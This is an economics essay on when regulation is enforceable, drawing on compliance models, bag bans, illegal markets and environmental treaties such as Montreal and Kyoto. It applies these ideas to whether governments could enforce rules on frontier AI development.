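# When regulation is enforceable: substitutes, compliance costs and frontier AI

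## What makes a rule enforceable

Enforceability is the degree to which an authority can make a rule change behaviour with the resources it is willing to commit. It varies widely. Almost every motorist in the world now uses unleaded petrol, whereas many Americans in the 1920s kept drinking despite a constitutional ban on the sale of alcohol. There are three main explanations for such differences. The first is that a rule holds when people have a cheap alternative to what it restricts. The second is that a credible rule creates the alternative, because companies invent what they need once they believe the authority is serious. The third emphasises enforcement itself, meaning how likely the authority is to catch violators and how heavily it punishes them. The disagreement matters for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, because one argument against restricting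 these models is that nothing else can do what they do, so developers and users would find a way round any restriction.

### Adopted, obeyed, effective

"Did the rule work?" can mean whether a government adopted the rule, whether people obey it, or whether it achieves its purpose. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, draws a similar distinction between implementation, compliance and effectiveness. Implementation means putting a commitment into practice through laws, regulations and institutions, which takes more than adoption because a legislature can pass a law and then do nothing about it. Compliance means that behaviour matches the rule, for whatever reason. Effectiveness means that the rule causes the desired change in behaviour. This is a modest standard, because a rule can change behaviour in the right direction without solving the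 underlying problem.

The level of compliance with a rule can be a poor measure of how much the rule changes behavior. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set catch quotas at roughly the number of whales the industry wanted to catch anyway. Reported compliance was nearly perfect, though the Soviet Union was later found to have falsified its figures, and the quotas changed almost nothing about what whalers did. By contrast, most drivers exceed speed limits, yet the limits seem to hold speeds down. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a duty to drive reasonably, most residents drove much as before, but the share of motorists going faster than 80 miles per hour rose from 2% to 5% in the first months. Raustiala cautions that most of the very fast drivers came from other states and that the new rule may have attracted them.

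A high rate of compliance with a treaty means little until one knows how far the treaty required governments to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrate this with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm, so she counts the wrong notes at concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and in a neighbouring district that has cut nothing. The counts are about equal, and she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But an orchestra that rarely rehearses will pick easier pieces, and governments choose their treaties in much the same way.

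Even compliance is hard to measure. Heyes (1998), in *Making Things Stick*, a survey of research on environmental enforcement, cites a US General Accounting Office estimate that 65% of regulated sources of air pollution may have been breaking their emission limits. An earlier study by the same office, from 1979, looked at sources that the Environmental Protection Agency had listed as compliant and found that only 3% were. Official compliance rates usually count a firm as compliant unless inspectors have caught it breaking the rules, so an agency that inspects less can report a higher rate.

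### The compliance condition

Suppose a firm cares only about money and treats a gamble as worth its average outcome. Heyes gives the standard condition under which such a firm obeys:

*c* ≤ *π* × *P*

Here *c* is the compliance cost, meaning everything the firm gives up by obeying, including new equipment, forgone profit and delay. *P* is the penalty, and *π* is the probability that the authority catches the firm and makes it pay. The expected penalty is *π* × *P*. The idea goes back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789, and Gary Becker revived it in 1968, according to Polinsky and Shavell's (2008) dictionary entry on the resulting theory of deterrence, *law, public enforcement of*.

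Suppose a factory would have to spend $2 million to comply with a rule. The fine for breaking it is $10 million, but the authority catches one violator in ten, so the expected penalty is $1 million. On average, the factory saves $1 million by breaking the rule.

If a supplier brings out a substitute that cuts the cost of obeying to $0.5 million, the factory will obey even though inspections and the fine have not changed, because obeying now costs less than the expected penalty of $1 million. The factory would also obey if the cost stayed at $2 million but inspectors caught three violators in ten, because the expected penalty would rise to $3 million. An observer who saw only that the factory had started to obey could not tell which change had caused it. This is a large part of why the three explanations are hard to separate in real cases, where substitutes and inspectors often arrive in the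 same decade.

Compliance costs also differ between firms, and are low for those with newer plants or better engineers. The share of firms that obey is therefore the share whose compliance cost is at or below the expected penalty. If a hundred factories have costs spread evenly between zero and $4 million, about 25 will obey when the expected penalty is $1 million, about 75 when it is $3 million, and all of them when it is $4 million. Heyes thinks most authorities cannot make every firm comply, because budgets and legislatures almost always limit expected penalties. A substitute that halved every factory's cost would raise the number that obey at $1 million from about 25 to about 50.

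Catching violators costs money too, which is why the definition of enforceability refers to what the authority is willing to bear. Heyes reports a 1986 estimate that preventing one more gallon of oil from spilling in US waters cost $5.50. Industry bore $3.98 of that, and the other $1.52, more than a quarter of the total, paid for extra Coast Guard patrols.

The condition is crude in at least two ways. First, most firms choose how far to comply, not just whether to comply. On Heyes's account, a factory cuts its pollution until cutting a little more would cost more than it saved in expected penalties. Second, people often obey for reasons unrelated to penalties. Raustiala remarks that most people would not commit murder even if it were legal. The condition probably fits best where a lot of money is at stake and no strong moral norm supports the rule.

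### Substitutes that the rule permits and substitutes that evade it

Cheap alternatives do not always make a rule easier to enforce. A permitted substitute, such as a legal refrigerant that replaces a banned one, meets the same need as the restricted thing and lowers the cost of compliance. An evading substitute, such as an illegal product or a foreign supplier, also meets that need but escapes the rule's reach.

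The factory in the example could also avoid the rule, rather than obey or violate it. Suppose it can lawfully buy the restricted part of its process from a company abroad for an extra $0.3 million. It will do so, because that is cheaper than obeying even with the new substitute ($0.5 million) and cheaper than the expected penalty ($1 million). Even if the authority caught every violator, the factory would still buy abroad, because doing so is not a violation. An illegal evading substitute does carry some risk for its sellers and buyers, but it draws people away from obeying whenever that risk is small or the need is strong.

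Chicago offers a clean example because it tried two rules on shopping bags in quick succession. In August 2015 the city banned plastic bags thinner than 2.25 thousandths of an inch from large stores, and a year later it extended the ban to all chains and franchises. The ban did not cover paper bags or thicker plastic ones. Several large retailers began handing out free plastic bags just over the limit, each containing about five times as much plastic as the old ones. The city dropped the ban on 1 January 2017 and a month later introduced a tax of 7 cents on every disposable paper or plastic bag, of any thickness.

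Homonoff, Kao and colleagues (2021), in *Skipping the Bag*, observed 24,002 shoppers at grocery stores in Chicago and in suburbs with neither the city's bag ban nor its later bag tax. During the ban, 82% of Chicago customers left with a disposable bag that the ban didn't cover, and more than 40% had a free thick plastic one. The share using a disposable bag did not change when the ban ended. The share fell by 33 percentage points under the tax compared with the ban, though about a quarter of the initial effect had worn off after a year. One weakness is that the observations began in November 2016, more than a year after the ban took effect, so the researchers had to infer its effect from what happened when it ended. Some shoppers may have kept habits formed under it.

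Chicago's ban on thin plastic bags failed even though stores complied with it. They replaced thin bags with thick ones, which contained so much plastic that the ban may have made things worse. The tax was much milder, since anyone could still take a bag by paying 7 cents. But it also applied to thick bags, while leaving bags brought from home untaxed.

### Elasticity and leakage

Economists measure how readily buyers give something up by its elasticity of demand, the percentage fall in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1%. A 10% price rise cuts purchases by about 2% if the elasticity is 0.2, and by about 20% if it is 2. Elasticity is small when substitutes are poor. People with diabetes buy nearly as much insulin after a price rise as before it, while buyers of one brand of bottled water can switch to another.

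Elasticity matters for enforcement because a restriction affects buyers much as a price rise does, by making the product more expensive, slower or riskier to get. When elasticity is low, buyers keep paying anyway. A seller who obeys the rule then gives up a lot of profit, which is part of the compliance cost, so sellers are more tempted to break the rule when buyers have no substitute. The economics of illegal markets starts from this point.

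Elasticity has a limitation for the present purpose. It measures how many buyers leave, and is silent on whether they go to something permitted or to something that evades the rule. It also depends on how broadly one draws the category. Shoppers gave up thin plastic bags at once when thick ones were free. Giving up disposable bags altogether was harder, and a fair number of them still did it for 7 cents. (The Chicago figures do not yield an elasticity in the strict sense, since the price rose from zero and no percentage rise from zero exists.)

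Leakage is the movement of a restricted activity to places or actors that the rule does not cover. Heyes uses the word for plain non-compliance, but leakage in the sense used here can occur even when everybody obeys. Taylor (2019), in *Bag leakage*, measured it for bans on plastic carryout bags in California. The bans eliminated 40 million pounds of carryout bags, but purchases of plastic trash bags rose by 12 million pounds, because shoppers had been using between 12% and 22% of their carryout bags as bin liners and now had to buy liners instead. Sales of small trash bags rose by 120%, and sales of tall ones by only 6%. Leakage thus offset 30% of the reduction by weight. Any claim that a restriction will "just move the problem elsewhere" needs an estimate of how much will move, because a rule may well be worth having at 30% leakage but not at 100%.

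### What a rule can require

How much a party gives up by obeying a rule depends first on the kind of rule. The table orders the kinds from those that usually require a party to give up the least to those that usually require the most.

| Kind of rule | What the regulated party must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Disclose what it is doing | A factory files its yearly emissions |
| Audit | Let someone check its work | An outside reviewer examines a plant's safety programme |
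| Equipment standard | Use a particular device or method | A plant fits a specified type of valve |
| Performance standard | Reach a measured result by any method | A builder shows that everyone can leave a building within a set time |
| Cap | Keep a total below a limit | Whalers stop at a yearly quota |
| Ban | Stop altogether | Stores give up thin plastic bags |

The order is only rough. The whaling quotas were caps and cost the whalers almost nothing, while a performance standard that no existing machine can meet may cost more than a cap would. Enforceability depends on how far the rule is from what the party would have done anyway, which Downs and colleagues call depth. In their model of two countries that would otherwise charge each other tariffs of 100%, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement as the agreed cut gets larger. The threat of a two-period suspension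 is enough to sustain a 5% cut in tariffs. Larger cuts need longer suspensions, and even the threat of permanent suspension can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general lesson that deeper rules need stronger enforcement seems right, so a good record with reporting duties is weak evidence about whether a cap or a ban could be enforced.

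Rules also differ in whether they prescribe means or ends, a central distinction in the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter on safety rules for hazardous industries. An equipment standard prescribes means. A performance standard prescribes an end and leaves the firm free to look for the cheapest way to reach it, which in the terms used above is a search for permitted substitutes. American policy favours performance standards. Since the early 1990s a presidential order has required federal agencies to specify performance objectives where feasible, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*. The drawback is that compliance is harder to check. An inspector can see whether a valve is there but has to measure an emission, and Heyes points out that monitoring equipment often gives only a noisy estimate. Coglianese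 (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, therefore advises regulators to look closely at how they would enforce each alternative before they choose one.

Frontier AI covers the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of developing them. An early definition, in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), is narrower and includes only highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. Developers need very large numbers of specialised chips, data centres to house and power them, and researchers who can turn computation and data into a better model. "Regulating AI" can mean any rule in the table. A government could require developers to report large training runs, let outside auditors test a model before its release, or install particular security equipment.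 It could also require developers to show that a model will not help anyone build a biological weapon, cap the computation used in training, or ban training above some level. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposes measures ranging from registration and reporting to licences for releasing models and potentially for developing them. Anyone who claims that AI regulation is unenforceable therefore has to say which rule they mean, because filing a report costs a developer very little, while a ban on training could cost it most of its business.

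## The view that cheap substitutes make rules hold

A cheap permitted substitute lets an authority enforce a rule with fewer inspectors and smaller fines. People who think that substitutes decide whether a rule works can draw on the economics of illegal markets, including those where buyers have no alternative, and the economics of treaties, which countries have to uphold without a government above them. Economists in both fields find that restrictions are easiest to sustain when people give up little by accepting them, but they also find exceptions that matter for AI.

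### What it costs to suppress a market

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, work out what it costs society to reduce consumption of a good by banning it and punishing its suppliers. Drugs are their main example. In their basic model, many sellers compete, anyone can enter the trade, and each extra unit costs the same to supply. The police catch some sellers, confiscate their goods and punish them. Sellers can spend money to lower this risk, for instance by using methods that are less efficient but harder to detect.

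Competition drives the price down until sellers just break even on average. Since a seller earns money only on goods that get through, the break-even price satisfies

price × (1 − *π*) = *k* + *A* + *π* × *F*

Here *π* is the probability that the police catch the seller, *k* is what a unit would cost to supply if the trade were legal, *A* is spending on avoidance per unit, and *F* is the punishment per unit in money terms. In words, the price times the chance of escaping equals the unit cost plus the expected penalty.

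Suppose a unit costs $10 to supply and sellers spend another $5 on avoidance. The police catch one seller in five, and the punishment is equivalent to a loss of $45 a unit. The expected cost is then $24 a unit, and dividing by 0.8, the share of sellers who get through, gives a price of $30, three times the legal price. A seller who gets through makes $15 a unit, while one who is caught loses $60. Four gains of $15 cancel one loss of $60, so the trade as a whole makes no profit even though most sellers do well. Becker and colleagues think this helps explain why successful traffickers have so much money for bribes.

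Enforcement against suppliers reduces consumption by raising the price, and the size of the reduction depends on the elasticity of demand. If the elasticity *e* is the same at every price, halving consumption requires the price to rise by a factor of 2^(1/*e*). At an elasticity of 0.5, the price must quadruple. Buyers then buy half as much at four times the price, so their spending doubles. At an elasticity of 2, the price has to rise by only 41%, and spending falls by 29%.

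| Elasticity of demand | Price that halves consumption, as a multiple of the old price | Total spending, as a multiple of the old total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

Total spending matters because sellers break even. Whatever buyers spend, suppliers use up in production, avoidance and punishment. A ban on something with poor substitutes therefore draws resources into the very trade that it is supposed to shrink. (If every punishment were a fine, part of that spending would simply pass to the government. Becker and colleagues doubt that fines could do the whole job, since some suppliers couldn't pay large ones.)

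The government's costs also depend on elasticity, because part of the cost of policing grows with the size of the trade and the number of sellers punished. When demand is elastic, the trade shrinks quickly as enforcement tightens, and the government may even end up spending less, whereas inelastic demand leaves most of the trade to police. This is probably the model's most direct support for the substitutes view, since enforceability depends on what costs an authority is willing to bear.

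Most estimates of the price elasticity of demand for illegal drugs are below 1, and they centre on about 0.5. Becker and colleagues warn that data on illegal prices and quantities are scarce, that estimates vary a good deal, and that demand for addictive goods is likely to be more elastic in the long run.

### When a costly ban is worth having

None of this means that a ban on a good without substitutes is always a mistake. When consumption falls by one unit, society loses that unit's social value, meaning its value to the user minus any harm to others. The cost of supplying the market changes as well, because total spending changes. Leaving aside what the government spends on policing, enforcement can pay only if

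social value of the last unit < price × (1 − 1/*e*)

Suppliers' costs can fall or rise when enforcement cuts consumption, depending on the elasticity of demand. For a good with a free-market price of $10 and an elasticity of 2, cutting consumption by one unit reduces those costs by $5, so enforcement may be worthwhile when the unit's social value is below $5. If the elasticity is 0.5, the same cut raises suppliers' costs by $10. Society then loses the unit and also bears the extra $10, so enforcement makes sense only if the unit's social value is below minus $10, which means that a unit for which the user would pay $10 must do more than $20 of harm to others.

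When demand is inelastic, a prohibition may be worth enforcing only if the good's social value is strongly negative. If the social value is positive, however small, Becker and colleagues conclude that the best level of enforcement is zero, even if the police could catch offenders for free.

Inelastic supply also makes enforcement more wasteful. Supply is inelastic when some sellers have much lower costs than others and would keep selling at a lower return. An extra cost per unit then comes partly out of those sellers' margins, so the price rises less and consumption falls less. Supply and demand elasticities enter the formula in the same way. If both were 0.5, the harm to others would have to exceed four times the price, compared with twice the price if supply were perfectly elastic. Becker and colleagues conclude that police should concentrate on small, young and financially weak suppliers,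 because those suppliers set the price. Pursuing the largest and most efficient suppliers may mostly waste resources.

The model also covers a permitted substitute, in the form of a taxed, legal version of the same good. In the example above, enforcement pushed the illegal price to $30. Suppose the government legalises the good, taxes it at $19 a unit, and keeps the same threat against anyone who sells it untaxed. The legal price is $29, underground sellers can't match it, and everyone sells legally. Consumption is about the same as under the ban, but the police no longer have offenders to catch and punish, and the tax brings in revenue.

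Here a legal option makes the same threat far cheaper to maintain, as the substitutes view predicts. The result assumes that the government can set whatever punishment it needs and that demand does not rise much once the good is legal. Becker and colleagues say the evidence on the second assumption is unclear. The comparison also does not help an authority that wants to eliminate a good entirely, since a tax leaves people free to buy it.

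### Treaties that have to enforce themselves

No authority can force a country to join a treaty, and members can usually leave. So Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, looked for agreements that last without outside enforcement. In the simplest case, no member gains by leaving such an agreement and no outsider gains by joining it.

In a simple model, 100 identical countries each decide whether to cut some form of pollution. Cutting costs a country *c* and brings a benefit of *b* to every country, including itself. In this example, *c* is 3*b*. A country that acts alone pays 3*b* and gets back *b*, so it won't act. If all 100 acted, each would pay 3*b* and receive 100*b*. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everybody does badly by following their own interest.

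Suppose countries can form a treaty whose members act whenever acting benefits them as a group. Two members would each pay 3*b* and receive 2*b*, so they would do nothing. Three members would each pay 3*b* and receive 3*b*, which is just enough to make acting worthwhile. None of the three gains by leaving, because the other two would then stop and the benefits would disappear. A fourth country has no reason to join, because it already benefits from what the three do, and joining would cost it 3*b* for an extra benefit of *b*.

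The stable treaty therefore has *c*/*b* members, rounded up to a whole number. It has 3 members when *c* is 3*b* and 50 when *c* is 50*b*. When *c* is below *b*, each country gains by acting alone, so no treaty is needed.

| Cost of acting | Members of the stable treaty | Total gain if all 100 countries acted | Total gain actually achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5*b* | No treaty needed | 9,950*b* | 9,950*b* |
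| 3*b* | 3 | 9,700*b* | 291*b* |
| 50*b* | 50 | 5,000*b* | 2,500*b* |
| 99*b* | 99 | 100*b* | 99*b* |

Among the cases that need a treaty, cooperation is widest where there is least to gain from it. A member stays only if its departure would bring the treaty down. When acting is expensive, a treaty needs many members to be worth having, so each of them is essential, but even full cooperation leaves countries only slightly better off. Where cooperation would be most valuable, a few countries are enough to make a treaty worthwhile, so the rest can stay out without bringing it down. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), Barrett used a linear version of the dilemma to show that full cooperation can be unsustainable among just three countries for some problems and sustainable among 200 for others.

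This only partly supports the substitutes view. If a substitute takes the cost of acting below *b*, countries will restrain themselves without enforcement. But a substitute that reduces the cost from 50*b* to 3*b* would shrink the stable treaty from 50 members to 3, so pollution would increase even though it had become cheaper to stop polluting.

That result may depend heavily on the model's simplicity, and other work gives more reason for hope. Karp and Simon, for example, calculate the smallest cost reduction that would support a coalition of any given size. In *Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies*, Barrett finds that machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air at a high but constant cost can, in some circumstances, significantly increase cooperation. Cheaper alternatives may well help treaties in general, but not every cost reduction necessarily does.

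### How trade sanctions change the result

A treaty can also hold because countries outside it lose something else they value, such as trade. In the earlier case where acting costs 3*b*, if all 100 countries belong, a country that leaves saves 3*b* and loses a benefit of *b*, so it gains 2*b*. If the other members would stop trading with it, and that would cost it more than 2*b*, it stays.

Getting to full membership is harder. Suppose members and outsiders do not trade with each other, and a country loses 0.1*b* for each trading partner it gives up. When 60 countries already belong, a country that joins has 60 partners, while one that stays out has 39. The extra 21 are worth 2.1*b*, slightly more than the 2*b* that joining costs. When fewer than 60 belong, a country does better by staying out. Each country therefore wants to join only if it expects enough others to join, which economists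 call a coordination game. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that creating such a game is the best that linking trade to a global problem can achieve.

Barrett (1998) argues in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* that a penalty that stops countries from leaving a treaty will also stop them from cheating. The worst a cheating member can do is behave as though it had left, so the same threat deters both. He therefore worries mainly about participation, and whether the threat against outsiders is credible.

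The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, passed that test. It banned trade between parties and non-parties in the chemicals and in products containing them. The parties never had to carry out this threat. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that it was credible because carrying it out would have prevented leakage, so the parties had their own reasons to go through with it.

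A similar threat would be much harder to make for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that capped greenhouse gas emissions from industrial countries. Making almost any product involves some emissions, so the threat would have to be to stop all trade, and few people would believe it. Kyoto's own penalty was weak. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but the next period's limit needed that country's consent, so it could ask for a generous one. Canada ratified the treaty, but in 2005 its emissions were about 30% above its target.

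Trade sanctions weaken the claim that substitutes are essential, because a country may accept a costly rule if exclusion would cost it more. But compliance costs still matter. If an action costs 50*b*, the threatened loss would have to exceed 49*b*, and Barrett points out that punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe.

### Montreal, Kyoto and national self-interest

Barrett's model assumes identical countries, but real countries differ, and a single large one may have reason to act alone. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein argues that US decisions largely determined how the two treaties fared, and that each treaty's expected costs and benefits to the United States guided its officials.

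The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion in 1985 dollars. It estimated the benefits at $3,575 billion if the treaty took effect, and at $1,373 billion if the United States alone did what the treaty required. Most of the value came from preventing skin cancer. In Barrett's terms, *c* was well below *b* for the United States. Prominent analyses of the Kyoto Protocol suggested that American costs would far exceed American benefits, and some of the most influential found a net loss for the United States even if every party complied.

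Sunstein claims that officials believed some version of these estimates and acted accordingly, not that the estimates were right. The agency may have wanted its treaty to look good, and forecasts of skin cancer deaths up to 2165 are bound to be rough. In Montreal's case, there is decent evidence that such estimates influenced officials. A participant in the Reagan administration's internal dispute described a cost-benefit study by the president's economic advisers as a major break in favour of controls.

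The United States would have gained by acting alone, but Sunstein argues that a treaty was still needed because American benefits nearly tripled when other countries joined, and because the case for acting was less clear elsewhere. European governments wanted to freeze production of the chemicals, while the Americans wanted to cut it by 95%. Developing countries accepted limits only with a ten-year delay and financial help.

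On Sunstein's account, whether a rule holds depends on its cost relative to its benefit, so a large enough benefit can make up for the lack of a cheap substitute. By the agency's figures, the United States would have gained by acting alone even if complying with the Montreal Protocol had cost more than 60 times as much. The treaty's success therefore does not show that cheap substitutes were necessary. They probably did matter politically, since the low expected cost weakened resistance from industry and the public.

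Two treaties are too few to show whether cheap substitutes make rules hold. Montreal had lower costs, larger benefits for the leading country, a credible trade threat and payments to poor countries, and Kyoto was weaker on every count. Barrett gives Montreal's design much more weight than Sunstein does, and thinks that protecting the ozone layer looks easy only in hindsight. Manufacturers may also have worked on replacements for these chemicals partly because they expected regulation, in which case the prospect of rules helped lower the expected cost.

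### The argument applied to AI

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) use the substitutes view in *The future of AI is already written* to argue that nobody can stop AI from automating human work. They published the essay through Mechanize, a company that hopes to speed up that automation, and they end it by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. They have a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the argument deserves an answer on its merits.

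Barnett and colleagues begin by arguing that inventions depend on earlier inventions and tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, for example, independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Barnett and colleagues infer that societies will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone decides, and that barriers can slow this process but not change where it ends.

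Regulation has held back nuclear power in the United States. They explain this apparent counterexample by arguing that a technology is easy to constrain when a substitute works about as well for nearly as little money. Countries without nuclear power can burn coal, oil or gas, or build dams. They think the real test is a technology with capabilities that nothing else provides. Their main example is nuclear weapons, and they also cite the printing press, industrial machinery and encryption. From these they conclude that when a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, "efforts to prevent its development will fail."

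They argue that AI belongs in this group because machines could in principle perform any task, so a country that refused it would soon fall far behind. They consider a possible substitute, AI tools that assist workers without replacing them, and reject it. A vacuum cleaner helps one person clean one room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They conclude that full automation will win in the long run because the tools will always depend on human time.

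Barnett and colleagues concede in the essay that it may be possible to delay a technology of this kind or regulate its use, but they think humans are unable to give it up altogether. Their argument is therefore about a permanent ban on development. It has little bearing on whether governments can enforce reporting duties, audits, safety standards or even a ten-year cap.

### From "costly to enforce" to "will fail"

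The lack of a substitute does not by itself show that a rule will fail, even if the rule is a permanent ban. Rules that hold when substitutes are cheap could still hold for some other reason when substitutes are poor. In Becker and colleagues' model, enforcement against suppliers reduces consumption at any elasticity above zero. When substitutes are poor, the reduction is expensive, and the government has to decide whether to pay for it.

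Whether a ban is worth its economic cost depends on the social value of what it restricts. Barnett and colleagues believe that full automation would bring enormous benefits, including cures for disease and much longer lives. If they are right, a ban would be a mistake at almost any cost. Someone who expects a serious chance of catastrophe would put the social value far below zero, and could accept the same account of elasticity while favouring a very costly ban. So the lack of a substitute doesn't settle whether a ban is justified, because that also depends on how dangerous the technology is.

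The cost of enforcement also depends on who the suppliers are. Becker and colleagues assume a trade that anyone can enter, so new sellers replace those whom the police remove. An industry with a few suppliers, each needing equipment that is hard to hide, might be much easier to control. But partial enforcement may achieve less for a ban on developing a technology than for a ban on drugs. Every dose of a drug has to be made and delivered, so stopping half of them achieves half of the ban's aim. If one developer breaks a ban on a technology and the resulting model spreads, the ban may do little more than cause delay.

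To claim that abstaining countries will fall behind, Barnett and colleagues have to assume that at least one capable country will defect, because a country falls behind only if its rivals go ahead. That assumption is plausible, but it depends on the size of the gains and the harms. In Barrett's model, a country that gives up more than 100*b* by holding back would be worse off even if every other country held back too, so no government should want the treaty. A country that gives up less than *b* will hold back on its own. The hard cases lie in between, where outside pressure such as a trade sanction can persuade a country to hold back.

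Fear of disaster can move a problem out of that middle range. Barrett (2012), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, finds that restraint can be self-enforcing when avoiding a catastrophic threshold has a very high net benefit, because no country wants to take the action that would push the world past it. Whether advanced AI has such a threshold is disputed, and governments would also need to agree roughly where it lies.

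Barnett and colleagues count a restriction as a failure if anyone eventually develops the technology. That standard is very hard to meet, and hard to test, because they can treat any ban that still holds as a delay that has not ended yet. They do much the same with human cloning. They admit that it appears to be a genuine counterexample, but reply that it became feasible only about a generation ago and that its advantages would take many decades to arrive. This reply no longer depends on substitutes, since cloning may have no substitute and still be easy to forgo if nobody gains much from it soon.

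A government may have more modest aims, such as gaining ten years to develop safety tests or preventing a rushed deployment during a crisis. A rule that achieved this and then collapsed would confirm Barnett and colleagues' prediction, but the government would still have got what it wanted.

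## The view that a credible rule creates substitutes and supporters

The simplest models of Becker and Barrett treat the cost of obeying a rule as fixed. People who hold the second view object that a rule can change this cost. When companies believe an authority will enforce a rule, they look for cheaper ways to comply, and whoever finds one gains a reason to defend the rule. A rule that looks unenforceable when a legislature passes it may therefore be easy to enforce ten years later. On this view, it is a mistake to wait for a cheap substitute before regulating, because few companies will pay to develop a replacement for something they can keep using freely.

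### Induced innovation

In 1932 the economist John Hicks argued that when something businesses use becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it or replace it. Economists call this induced innovation. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) describes how environmental economists extended the idea from prices to rules. They treat a pollution limit as an extra cost of polluting, which companies can at least partly avoid by inventing a cleaner method.

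Suppose a factory spends $1 million a year on a solvent. Its engineers think they could develop a water-based process that does the same job for $1.2 million a year, after $1 million of research. The factory would not fund that research. Then a new rule requires filters and permits that raise the cost of using the solvent to $1.6 million a year. The new process would now save $0.4 million a year and repay the research in two and a half years. Once the process exists, even a complete ban on the solvent would leave the factory paying only $0.2 million a year more than before the rule.

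Estimates of the effect vary a lot in size but are fairly consistent in direction. Dugoua cites work by David Popp in which a 10% rise in energy prices increased patenting on energy-saving technology by about 0.6% in the short run and 3.5% in the long run. She also cites Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who found that a 10% rise in petrol prices increased patents on clean cars by 8% to 10%. Patent counts are a poor guide to whether any of the inventions became cheap enough to use.

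### The weak and strong Porter hypotheses

Michael Porter, a Harvard economist, made a bolder claim in 1991 and developed it with Claas van der Linde in 1995. The weak form of the Porter hypothesis is that strict environmental rules cause companies to innovate. The strong form is that this innovation more than repays the cost of complying, so the rules leave companies better off.

Enforceability requires much less than the strong version claims. A company obeys a rule once compliance costs less than the expected penalty, even if complying still costs it money. If the strong version held everywhere, obeying would be profitable and authorities would hardly need inspectors.

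Stefan Ambec and colleagues reviewed two decades of research in 2013 and found good support for the weak version and mixed results for the strong one. In a 2014 comparison of OECD countries, Silvia Albrizio and colleagues found no evidence that tighter environmental policy permanently raised or lowered productivity. That counts against both the strong version and the claim that environmental rules do lasting damage to industry.

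The obvious objection to the strong version is that a company that could make money by cleaning up would already have done so. Porter replies that managers overlook savings until a rule makes them search. This must sometimes be true, but the savings seem to cover only part of the cost. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) cites an estimate for 11 industries in which each dollar that companies reported spending on pollution control raised their total costs by about 80 cents. Savings elsewhere therefore offset about a fifth of the spending, whereas the strong version requires total costs to fall. The paper also cites a study of the steel industry that found total costs rising by as much as $12 for each reported dollar.

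### Dugoua's ratchet

Dugoua uses induced innovation to answer Barrett's gloomy result that treaties attract wide membership mainly when members have little to gain from cooperating. She points out that most such models hold the cost of cutting pollution constant over time. If cutting pollution now makes it cheaper to cut more later, a series of treaties can achieve what a single treaty could not:

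1. Governments agree on a modest cut, roughly what industry thinks it can manage, and back it with a credible penalty.
2. Companies conclude that the old method will become more expensive, so they pay for research on replacements.
3. Research and practice reduce the cost of the next cut.
4. Governments agree on a stricter target, which they would have rejected at the start, and the process repeats.

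Dugoua does not solve a formal model, but she suggests a simple one in which each further cut costs less the more emissions were cut in earlier periods. Suppose the first 1% of emissions costs $1 million to eliminate, the second costs $2 million, and so on up to $100 million for the last. Governments will accept any step that costs no more than $50 million, so they agree to cut emissions by 50%. If making that cut halves the cost of every remaining step, the last 1% now costs $50 million, and governments can agree to a complete ban.

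The Montreal Protocol followed much the same course. In 1987, after negotiators had failed to get a full ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, the parties agreed to cut them by 50% by 1998. Dugoua finds that patents on replacement chemicals rose after 1987. The parties agreed to the full ban in the amendments of 1990 and 1992, which Dugoua considers the treaty's real success.

Cheaper cuts do not help every treaty. In Barrett's simple model, a fall in the cost of acting from 50*b* to 3*b* reduced the stable treaty from 50 members to 3. The ratchet probably avoids this problem only when countries also lose something by leaving. Suppose a country outside the treaty would lose trade worth 20*b*. If acting costs 50*b*, the country gains 49*b* by leaving, which outweighs the lost trade. If research reduces the cost to 15*b*, it gains only 14*b* by leaving, so the trade threat is enough to keep it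 in. Dugoua stresses that Montreal's trade restrictions made the first agreement binding. An unenforced pledge would give companies little reason to start the research.

Progressive tightening can also stall. If every success brings a stricter demand, a company may prefer not to succeed, or may hide what it has learned. Competition weakens this incentive, since a company that has patented a replacement gains when the authority tightens the rule. Politics can also prevent tightening. Schmalensee and Stavins (2018) concluded in *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* that partisan conflict had made it impossible to amend that law, so cheaper technology alone would not have been enough to bring about stricter requirements.

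### The temptation to wait

Research takes years, and a company that pays for it is betting that the rule will still be in force when it finishes. In the solvent example, suppose the research costs $1 million and the new process would be useful for five years. The process would then save $2 million if the rule lasts. If the authority abandons the rule, the factory goes back to the solvent and the research money is wasted. Ignoring interest, the research is worthwhile only if the rule has a more than 50% chance of lasting. The company expects to gain $0.6 million if that chance is 80%, and to lose $0.4 million if it is 30%.

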